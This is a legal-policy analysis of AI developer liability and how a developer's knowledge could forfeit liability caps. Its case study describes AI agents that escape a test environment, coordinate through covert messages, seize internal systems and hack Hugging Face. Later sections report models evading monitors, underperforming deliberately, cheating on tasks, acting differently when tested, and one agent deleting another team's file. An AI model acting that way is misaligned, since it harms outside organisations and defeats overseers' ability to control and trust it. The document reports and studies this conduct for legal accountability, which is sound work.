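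This weakens the argument for immunity in exchange for audits, because a legislature that can require audits doesn't need to offer developers anything in return. Immunity might still be worth offering for something the law can't easily compel, such as a thorough search for failures that no required test covers.

### Defences for developers that test in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting crime or discriminating unlawfully. A developer has a defence if it discovers a violation through a complaint, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

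Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the developer substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency. Following the framework alone is therefore not a complete defence.

These defences are much narrower than a liability shield. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, mostly through civil penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure. The defences don't apply to a victim's negligence claim. They also matter little for misalignment, because a developer whose model acts against the developer's wishes will rarely have had one of the banned purposes.

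Texas law does, however, offer a useful idea for a forfeiture rule. It gives a company a defence for discovering a violation, whereas under most of the rules in shipping, oil and copyright law, discovering a problem puts a company's protection at risk. The defence's weakness is that it doesn't expressly require the developer to fix the violation. (A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them.) A law on liability caps could provide that a developer would not lose its cap because of a test result if it responded promptly and adequately.

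### The AI LEAD Act

Other bills would give victims more ways to sue and would not cap developers' liability. Under these bills, a developer's knowledge would affect whether it was liable, but a liable developer would owe the whole loss.

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2937, the U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), in September 2025. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

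The developer's knowledge matters most in claims for failure to warn. Claimants would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time (constructive knowledge). The developer could therefore be liable for not warning customers even if nobody had read the transcripts of the payments agent's 12 false reports.

The Act measures this knowledge at the time the product "left the developer's control". But customers usually use a model by sending requests to computers that the developer runs or rents, so the model may never leave the developer's control. A court could sensibly count everything the developer learned before the accident. A developer might argue instead that only its knowledge on release day mattered, which would excuse it for ignoring failures it discovered later.

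To prove careless design, claimants normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The Act defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result from the usual development process, so a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody designed the agent to lie. Claimants would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable, and the 12 false reports would be strong evidence that it was.

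The fourth ground imposes strict liability. A developer would owe damages for a defective product even if it had "exercised all possible care", whether or not it knew of the defect. The product must have been unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", but only the use has to be foreseeable. The defect must also have existed "at the time of sale or distribution", which could exclude a model that does damage during internal testing.

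Companies might have trouble suing under the Act. The heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the provision that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If an agent damaged a hospital company's network, it is unclear whether the company could sue.

The Act would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, whether in agreements with businesses or in consumers' terms of service. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even one over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, showed that the bill had gone no further than referral to that committee by June 2026.

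The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would similarly have given developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Foreseeability depends on what the developer should have anticipated, so this duty also covers more than actual knowledge.

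### Hawley and Murphy on hacking by agents

Hawley returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. He described a plan that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The plan would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill by 1 October.

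A victim would have to prove recklessness to get past an immunity under the RISE Act, but to win the new claim under Hawley's plan. A victim who could prove only negligence would fail in both cases, but should still be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim under Hawley's plan, unless that bill displaced state law.

Hawley's announcement did not settle whether a developer must have been aware of the risk. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he has applied the word to OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face intrusion, including both the test that led to it and the company's reported failure to act after discovering it. This suggests he means the word to cover what companies do after learning of a danger as well as how they build their models. However, a court would apply the bill's wording, not his description of one incident.

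Criminal liability raises a harder problem. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. The developer of an AI agent may never have wanted the agent to enter the victim's network. Ohm thought that state accident law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support civil cases, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Civil cases would then not depend on what the developer knew.

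### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu reported that it would help third parties sue. These people usually have no contract with the developer to protect them. The same day, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat announced a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

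The published descriptions leave open what a claimant would have to prove about the developer's knowledge. A draft could make suing easier by presuming that the developer was negligent, imposing strict liability, or confirming that developers owe strangers a duty of care. In the last case, a claimant would still have to show what the developer knew or should have found out.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

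In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The more radical is Tsalidis' *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". A developer couldn't defend itself by proving that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

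The ARCH Act defines catastrophic harm to include at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. A developer whose model caused harm on that scale would be liable for all of it, even if it had been careful. Victims would have an incentive to show that property damage exceeded $1 billion, because below that they would generally have to prove fault or a defect. SB 3444 used nearly the same thresholds for deaths and property damage, but to remove liability.

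Foreseeability still matters for a developer that publishes its model's weights. For five years after release, it would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any version of the model. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm is reasonable, since the developer can't control what others do with the weights, but it would make pre-release evaluations important evidence again.

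The ARCH Act justifies strict liability by comparing frontier AI to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, whose risks reasonable care can't eliminate. The comparison fits a model that can break into critical infrastructure much better than one that drafts letters, though the bill partly addresses this by covering only catastrophes. A larger weakness is that the bill requires no insurance, so victims could go unpaid if the developer went bankrupt.

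The second bill, Tsalidis' *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat frontier models as products under a state's existing law. A model could be defective for lack of a warning if the developer "knew or should have known" of a risk. In deciding whether a model was defective, the court would also consider how well the developer had tested it, including whether people could stop it under realistic conditions. A developer would therefore gain little by avoiding tests, because the missing tests would count against it.

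The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. They would be expected to document any decision to release a model despite identified risks. If a developer couldn't produce the relevant records, the court could infer that the records would have hurt its case. Deleting the 12 transcripts could then hurt the payments agent's developer as much as producing them. Legislators could add this rule to a liability cap to help claimants prove what the developer knew.

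### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration also favours liability, but mostly under existing law. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to do so.

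This approach avoids the forfeiture problem because there is no cap to lose. But it depends on courts being willing and able to hold developers liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported experts' doubts that American law covers rogue agents. Eastland also found that it is unsettled how much of the blame a user who instructs an agent shares. If developers can usually win these cases, leaving accidents to existing law could protect them almost as well as a statute would, without requiring them to publish or test anything.

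Some federal proposals would instead limit developers' liability. A "light-touch" policy framework described by The Fulcrum opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability. Like Ball's proposal, such a rule would be much harder to apply to misalignment than to misuse.

In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was drafting a broader bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. The reported terms did not include a cap on damages or an immunity, and the negotiators had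 not published a text.

Congress can create a duty of care that only the government may enforce, so a statutory duty may not give victims a negligence claim. The draft would also override state AI laws, and its effect on victims would depend on how broad the override was. Most accident claims arise under state law, so if Congress overrode those claims along with the states' AI regulations and put nothing in their place, developers would have an immunity that no misconduct could forfeit. The Great American AI Act avoided this by expressly preserving common-law claims. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, narrowed the override further to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

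## What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Different teams at OpenAI had noticed different signs of trouble over the previous six weeks, but the company says the responsible leaders did not grasp the significance of some of them. No cap or safe harbour protected OpenAI, so no court has to decide whether it forfeited one. Still, these warnings would count very differently under the forfeiture tests from older laws and the Illinois bill.

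### Six weeks of warnings

An OpenAI technical report gives the fullest public account of the warnings. The company had good reason to present itself favourably, but also admitted several things that a claimant could use.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May | Tried to get around limits on internet access, left one another messages in an internal system and, by 26 May, got online without permission | Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of the messages and internet access |
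| 26–27 June | Took control of the internal system during a cybersecurity evaluation | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the system so heavily that it failed | After another alert, responders discovered the takeover. OpenAI shut the system down and revoked the agents' credentials |
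| 5–7 July | | OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, reported a flaw to the software's maker and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got online again and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day |

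In July the agents escaped through a weakness OpenAI had not known about, separate from the ones it had just blocked. The company's best defence is that it could not have repaired a flaw nobody had found. But by 7 July it knew that agents in these evaluations looked for weaknesses and used them. It could have kept the evaluations paused until it had a way to contain agents that found a new one.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The observation in May was perhaps the most useful. The agents that resumed exchanging messages on 8 July had trained while agents could message one another and get online. If OpenAI had closed off that access in May, these agents might never have learned to use it.

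The company also wrote that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. This leaves open whether those leaders knew about the takeover, and it does not cover the people who ran the evaluations. OpenAI's own responders had worked out on 27 June that the agents were using the system to send messages. Yet eight days later, that information apparently either had not reached their leaders or had reached them without an explanation of why it mattered.

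### Did OpenAI find out for itself?

Accounts differ on who alerted whom. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats this version.

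The technical report gives a different sequence. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across one of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

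The technical report is probably more reliable, because it gives dates and describes exchanges that Hugging Face could easily contradict if they were wrong. According to the report, OpenAI detected its agents' misbehaviour itself but needed Hugging Face's help to confirm whom they had attacked.

Both versions put the discovery days after the intrusion ended, so the disagreement doesn't affect what OpenAI knew beforehand. But it could matter under a rule like the one for oil spills, where a company that fails to report loses its liability cap. If the duty to report began when staff connected the two events, OpenAI met it the same day. If the duty began when the agents got online on 8 July, because OpenAI's logs gave the company reason to know, the report was 12 days late.

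### What LASST alleges

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against hacking, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit claims OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards.

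*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST has two theories about who had the necessary knowledge. One is that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. The other is that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

If a court treated a model's knowledge as its developer's, the developer would "know" about almost anything its model did on purpose. A liability shield that is lost through actual knowledge would then fail in most cases of misalignment, however careful the people at the company had been. Courts attribute the knowledge of employees and other human representatives to a company, but extending that rule to software would be a large step.

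A California law signed in 2025 helps LASST by barring developers from using the defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. But removing that defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

The theory about employees fits the ordinary rules better, but the published facts give it limited support. OpenAI's responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which is hard to reconcile with wilful blindness. Advising that a run need not stop may have been a bad mistake, but it differs from refusing to find out what the agents were doing. LASST would need evidence such as a message telling staff not to investigate further.

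LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without authorisation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported that LASST does not seek damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another law. OpenAI called the intrusion serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

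In November, four other nonprofits, whose lawyers included one from LASST, brought a similar claim against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the July intrusion and asks for an injunction.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation in which his office subpoenaed the company in September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of engaging in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models.

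The state's main allegation about knowledge is that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) similarly accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI agrees that it knew some safeguards were off, because it had turned them off to measure what the models could do. But it could have known this and still expected the test environment to contain the models.

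The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summarised this as an allegation that OpenAI had ignored obvious signs. That summary omits "or missed", which matters because ignoring a sign you have understood may be reckless, whereas missing one may be only negligent. California does not have to choose between the two because the Unfair Competition Law requires neither recklessness nor negligence.

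The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That could be powerful evidence, depending on when OpenAI learned of the incidents. If staff had noticed dozens of them before July, OpenAI could hardly call an escape surprising. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old logs, they would help show what it should have known, but not what its staff actually knew at the time.

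California is seeking an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, repayment of money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant only $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled about its testing.

The best evidence of what people at OpenAI knew would be the company's internal messages from 27 June and from 5 to 7 July. California may not have them. According to its complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders.

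In a reply that Smalley quotes from CNBC, OpenAI said it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The company pointed to its own technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. It also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

That last argument both helps and hurts OpenAI. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI's precautions may not have been much worse than its competitors', which would weaken a charge of gross negligence. But a problem that every lab has identified is also foreseeable.

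### Would OpenAI have lost a cap?

The likely results below assume that a law had capped what OpenAI owed Hugging Face and that Hugging Face's losses exceeded the cap. They rely only on published facts, so OpenAI's internal messages could change them. The Illinois row also assumes that the intrusion caused more than $1 billion of property damage, although the reported harm appears to be far below that and involves no deaths or injuries.

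| Test | If only leaders count as the company | If on-call staff count too |
|---|---|---|
| Convention recklessness | Keeps the cap | Almost certainly keeps it |
| Managing-officer knowledge | Probably loses it | Loses it |
| Gross negligence | Could go either way, but probably keeps it | Could go either way |
| Knowledge of a specific failure | Depends on what leaders knew about the takeover | Probably loses it |
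| Illinois wording | Probably keeps the shield | Keeps it under the criminal meaning of "recklessly", but may lose it under the civil one |

Hugging Face would have its strongest case against the decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July. Responders had discovered two days earlier that agents had taken control of an internal system, and the intrusion followed within a week. The advice of 27 June looks worse in some ways, because nobody stopped the agents, but it is less closely connected to the harm, because OpenAI eventually shut the system down and the agents then had to find another way out.

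The shipping convention's test would comfortably protect OpenAI, because nothing published shows that any leader expected the agents to break into another company. The repairs of 5 and 6 July suggest that people thought they had dealt with the problem. A court could still infer awareness, as one did against Qantas, but Qantas had seen the same kind of damage before, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen agents attack OpenAI's own systems. The alleged earlier misuse of outsiders' resources would help Hugging Face's case only if someone senior had understood it.

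The American shipowners' test is much harder for OpenAI to meet, because it covers what managers should have known and requires the owner to prove that they did not know. Hugging Face would first have to show that negligence caused the intrusion, perhaps by arguing that OpenAI should have kept the evaluations paused. OpenAI would then have to prove that no manager with authority over the faulty work knew or should have known of the negligence. Those managers would plainly include the leaders responsible for incident response. It would not help them to say that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent, since their own staff had investigated the messages and they could have asked the staff about them.

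OpenAI could argue that the on-call advice was like a helmsman's wrong turn, a mistake by a properly trained junior employee. That argument might work if the company had clear rules on when to stop a run and the staff broke them. If it had no such rules, the fault lay with the managers who should have written them. The argument also doesn't cover the resumption on 7 July, which managers probably approved or should have reviewed.

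Gross negligence is the hardest standard to rule in or out. As the judge in the BP case read it, it doesn't require awareness of the risk. OpenAI had disabled safeguards that would normally have stopped its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. This may have been necessary for the evaluation, but it left the test environment and the monitoring as the main protections. The judge in the BP case held that skipping one check on the well called for more care with the next, and similar reasoning would require OpenAI to take signs of escape especially seriously. Pausing an internal evaluation for another week would also have done little harm compared with the damage that hundreds of capable hacking agents could do.

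But OpenAI did far more than BP's supervisors did. It investigated, shut down the affected system, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker. The industry also had no agreed standard for deciding when such evaluations could safely resume. OpenAI's conduct from 5 to 7 July looks more like ordinary negligence, if it was negligent at all. California's allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies could change this. If one of those policies required a longer pause or a senior review after a takeover, a court could use it as the standard for judging OpenAI's conduct.

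After 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation entirely and at first cut off all outbound network access for this kind of work. Hugging Face would want to argue that OpenAI could have done the same on 5 July. American courts usually don't accept later precautions as proof of negligence, but they may allow evidence of them if the company disputes that they were possible.

The copyright-style test asks whether a company knew about a specific failure, so the result depends on how the law defines the failure. If it means the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know until 20 July and then acted quickly. If it means the weaknesses that the agents had used by early July, OpenAI knew about them and blocked them. OpenAI risks failing the test only if the failure is defined as agents breaking out of their limits during cybersecurity evaluations.

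That broader description makes the most sense for a developer. OpenAI could stop the evaluations or cut them off from every network without knowing which weakness the agents would find next. It therefore knew enough to do something about the problem, which was the Fourth Circuit's test in the case against Cox. A court would still have to decide whether repairing the known weaknesses was a reasonable response. It probably wasn't enough, given that the agents had been trying to get around their limits since early May.

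The harm seems to have been too small for the Illinois shield to apply, so OpenAI would have faced ordinary negligence claims. If the same conduct had caused $1.5 billion of property damage, OpenAI could have claimed complete immunity. It would probably have kept that immunity under the criminal meaning of "recklessly", because nothing published shows that anyone consciously disregarded a risk of harm that large. Under the civil meaning, OpenAI might have lost the immunity by carelessly failing to discover the danger.

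OpenAI would also have had to satisfy the bill's publication conditions, which depend on a model's release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the model as "released". According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never meant to release, although a version of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case could depend on how the bill treats unreleased models, which is unclear.

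### If the on-call staff count as the company

The people who responded on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages and using an internal system to reach places they should not. Attributing their knowledge to OpenAI adds a lot to what the company knew, but much less to its awareness of danger, because staff who advised that the run need not stop presumably did not expect a disaster. The convention test therefore gives almost the same result in both columns of the table, while the tests based on what a reasonable person would have understood become less favourable to OpenAI when the responders' knowledge is counted.

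The case for gross negligence is stronger because Hugging Face could rely on the advice of 27 June as well as the resumption on 7 July. The on-call staff left the agents running for eight more days, during which the agents kept control of the system. However, the staff may have reasonably believed that the activity was confined to a test of how well agents could hack.

OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which also leaves unclear who made the decision. If they were advising someone more senior, that person also knew about the alert, and OpenAI can't blame junior staff alone. If nobody more senior was involved, the company had in practice left the decision to whoever was on call. A court could then treat the staff's decision as the company's own, although the English judge in the Solong case would probably have wanted proof that the company had given them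 real authority.

Even with the on-call staff included, the knowledge was divided. A team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, responders had seen the messages in June, and responders had found the takeover in July. Anyone who put these facts together would have known that the agents could get online, cooperate and seize control of systems, and might well have predicted an attack on an outsider. American courts disagree on whether to combine knowledge in this way. Combined knowledge would not prove recklessness under the convention test, which requires that somebody was aware of the probable loss.

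A company can protect its cap by leaving alarming reports with junior staff if only leaders' knowledge counts, but it could lose the cap over one engineer's misjudgement if every employee's knowledge counts. A statute could avoid both problems by treating leaders as knowing about an escape or takeover 72 hours after any employee confirms it. If the responders' findings on 27 June had confirmed an escape or takeover, OpenAI's leaders would have been treated as knowing about it by 30 June, a week before the evaluations resumed.

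## What evaluation results can prove about a developer's knowledge

Few claimants will have evidence like OpenAI's dated account of its own alerts, so most would have to start from published evaluation results. These results are good evidence that a developer knew its model sometimes misbehaved, but much weaker evidence that it knew serious harm was likely.

### What the published results show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore knew before release that Astra still did some things serious enough to flag. But the comparison doesn't give a rate of harm, because half as many flags could mean 5 in 54,000 tasks or 500, and flagged behaviour in a simulation causes no actual loss.

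The card's findings about monitoring could hurt OpenAI more. Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. If Astra later caused harm, OpenAI could hardly rely on its monitors having detected nothing. But the testers had asked for the evasion, so the results don't show that Astra evades monitors unprompted. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which is evidence against recklessness.

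What a claimant can prove also depends on dates. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and six days later added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Someone whom Astra harmed in October could use the September warning as evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time, but couldn't use the November card that way unless OpenAI had run the underlying tests by then.

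Anthropic's June 2026 card, since updated, covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In tests of the model's behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to its earlier Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore knew that its new model was not its best behaved. It could reply that customers were already using a model that behaved about as well, but a more capable model can do more damage with the same bad behaviour. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, similarly warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant.

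Outside testers also publish results. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

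Google presumably knows about the 62.8% figure now. The tracker doesn't show that Google knew earlier, but Google's own tests might, as might a private evaluation if it bought one from Gray Swan, which sells them to developers. The figure is also weak evidence of harm, because an agent that tampers with a scoring program has cheated but may have hurt nobody. Claimants could make better use of the comparison with Google's own Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs. It shows that a lower rate was achievable, which helps to prove negligence rather than knowledge.

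Two tests run in good faith can also give opposite results. OpenAI says in its card that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. AISI tested Astra before release but published on 28 September, so a claimant would want to know when OpenAI first saw the results. American hearsay rules may stop a claimant from using an outside report to prove how the model behaves, but the claimant can still use it to prove that the developer had been warned, which is often the point in dispute.

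### One run in a billion

Under the shipping convention, the owner must have known that the loss would "probably" happen. For a product that runs millions of times a day, whether a loss was probable depends on whether the court considers a single run or all of them together.

If a model runs 10 million times a day and causes serious harm in one run in a billion, it will run 3.65 billion times a year and cause about 3.65 serious events on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one serious event in a year is 1 − e^−3.65, or about 97%.

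| What the court counts | Runs | Chance of at least one serious event |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| One customer making 1,000 runs a day, over a year | 365,000 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| All customers, over a day | 10 million | About 1% |
| All customers, over 30 days | 300 million | About 26% |
| All customers, over a year | 3.65 billion | About 97% |

The chance that somebody is harmed passes 50% after about 69 days. The developer can truthfully say that any given run was almost certainly safe and any given customer almost certain to be unharmed, but the claimant is also right that somebody was almost certain to be harmed within a year.

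The Singapore judges in the missing-package case counted the individual package, which would favour the developer. Baker's reading of "such loss" in the Solong case favours the claimant, because on that reading it doesn't matter which victim the owner had in mind. The Restatement (Third) of Torts addresses a similar problem in defining intent. It observes that a company running a large enough operation can be sure someone will get hurt, and suggests confining the substantial-certainty rule to cases where the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small, localised group.

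For an AI developer, it seems better to measure the likelihood of harm over a year of use by all customers, because managers approve a release for everyone at once. But this makes "probably" very easy to satisfy. A large carmaker also knows that people will die in its cars this year. If that knowledge alone ended a cap, a company could lose its cap just by having enough customers that one would eventually be hurt. Courts would then have to rely on the rule's other requirement, recklessness, and decide whether the risk was unjustified given the benefits and the precautions available.

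Even when failures are counted by the year, neither a test report showing the failure rate nor a sales forecast of 10 million runs a day would prove that somebody in authority understood how many failures to expect. A launch memo showing the failure rate multiplied by the forecast number of runs would come close.

### How uncertain the rates are

No developer could measure a serious failure rate of one in a billion before release. If a model completes n independent test runs without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Completing 54,000 runs without a failure would rule out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow more than 500 failures a day at 10 million runs a day. Ruling out rates above one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure, or 300 days of use at that volume.

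Anyone who offers a court such a rate is therefore extrapolating, and small errors in the rate matter. If the true rate were one in 10 billion, the yearly chance of a serious event would be about 31%, not 97%. If it were one in 100 million, the developer would expect about 36 such events a year.

The calculation also assumes that a failure in one run doesn't make failures in other runs more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt this where agents share their work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If serious failures came in linked groups of ten, the model would still cause 3.65 a year on average, but the chance of any in a given year would drop to about 31%. The developer could then say that harm was improbable, although a year with any serious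 failures would have at least ten.

Cheating is easier to measure than catastrophe because it is much more common, but published rates vary widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts at hacking tasks by 22 models and found that 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. These percentages have different denominators and cover different models, so they are not directly comparable. Kouremetis also found that the strictest warning in the experiment reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it made four models cheat more.

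Testers qualify their own results. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cheating. Gray Swan's 4.1% figure for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a rule removed the liability cap at 5%, a court could not tell from that test whether the model was above or below the threshold.

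### Artificial tests, disputed thresholds and hindsight

Testers often create worse conditions than customers would meet. AISI simulated every action and switched off the classifiers that normally block unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI built some of its conversation tests from cases that its models were already handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A claimant who presented those rates as typical of ordinary use would mislead the court. Some models also act differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned a behavioural benchmark.

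Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported from real use and rates 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many runs went well. The reports could still put a developer on notice that its agents delete things.

In June, OpenAI published a method that replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how the model will behave after release. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), the method exposed one kind of cheating before launch. A developer with such a forecast will find it harder to dismiss a bad result as an artefact of the test.

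Courts would also need to know how bad a result has to be, and developers disagree. In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. One of OpenAI's tests for its "Critical" level is whether a model can attack "many" well-protected systems unaided, but the test doesn't specify how many. OpenAI later released Astra at that level with stronger protections. A model's crossing of its developer's own threshold therefore proves that managers knew it was dangerous in the wrong hands or on the wrong task, but not that they took an unjustified risk.

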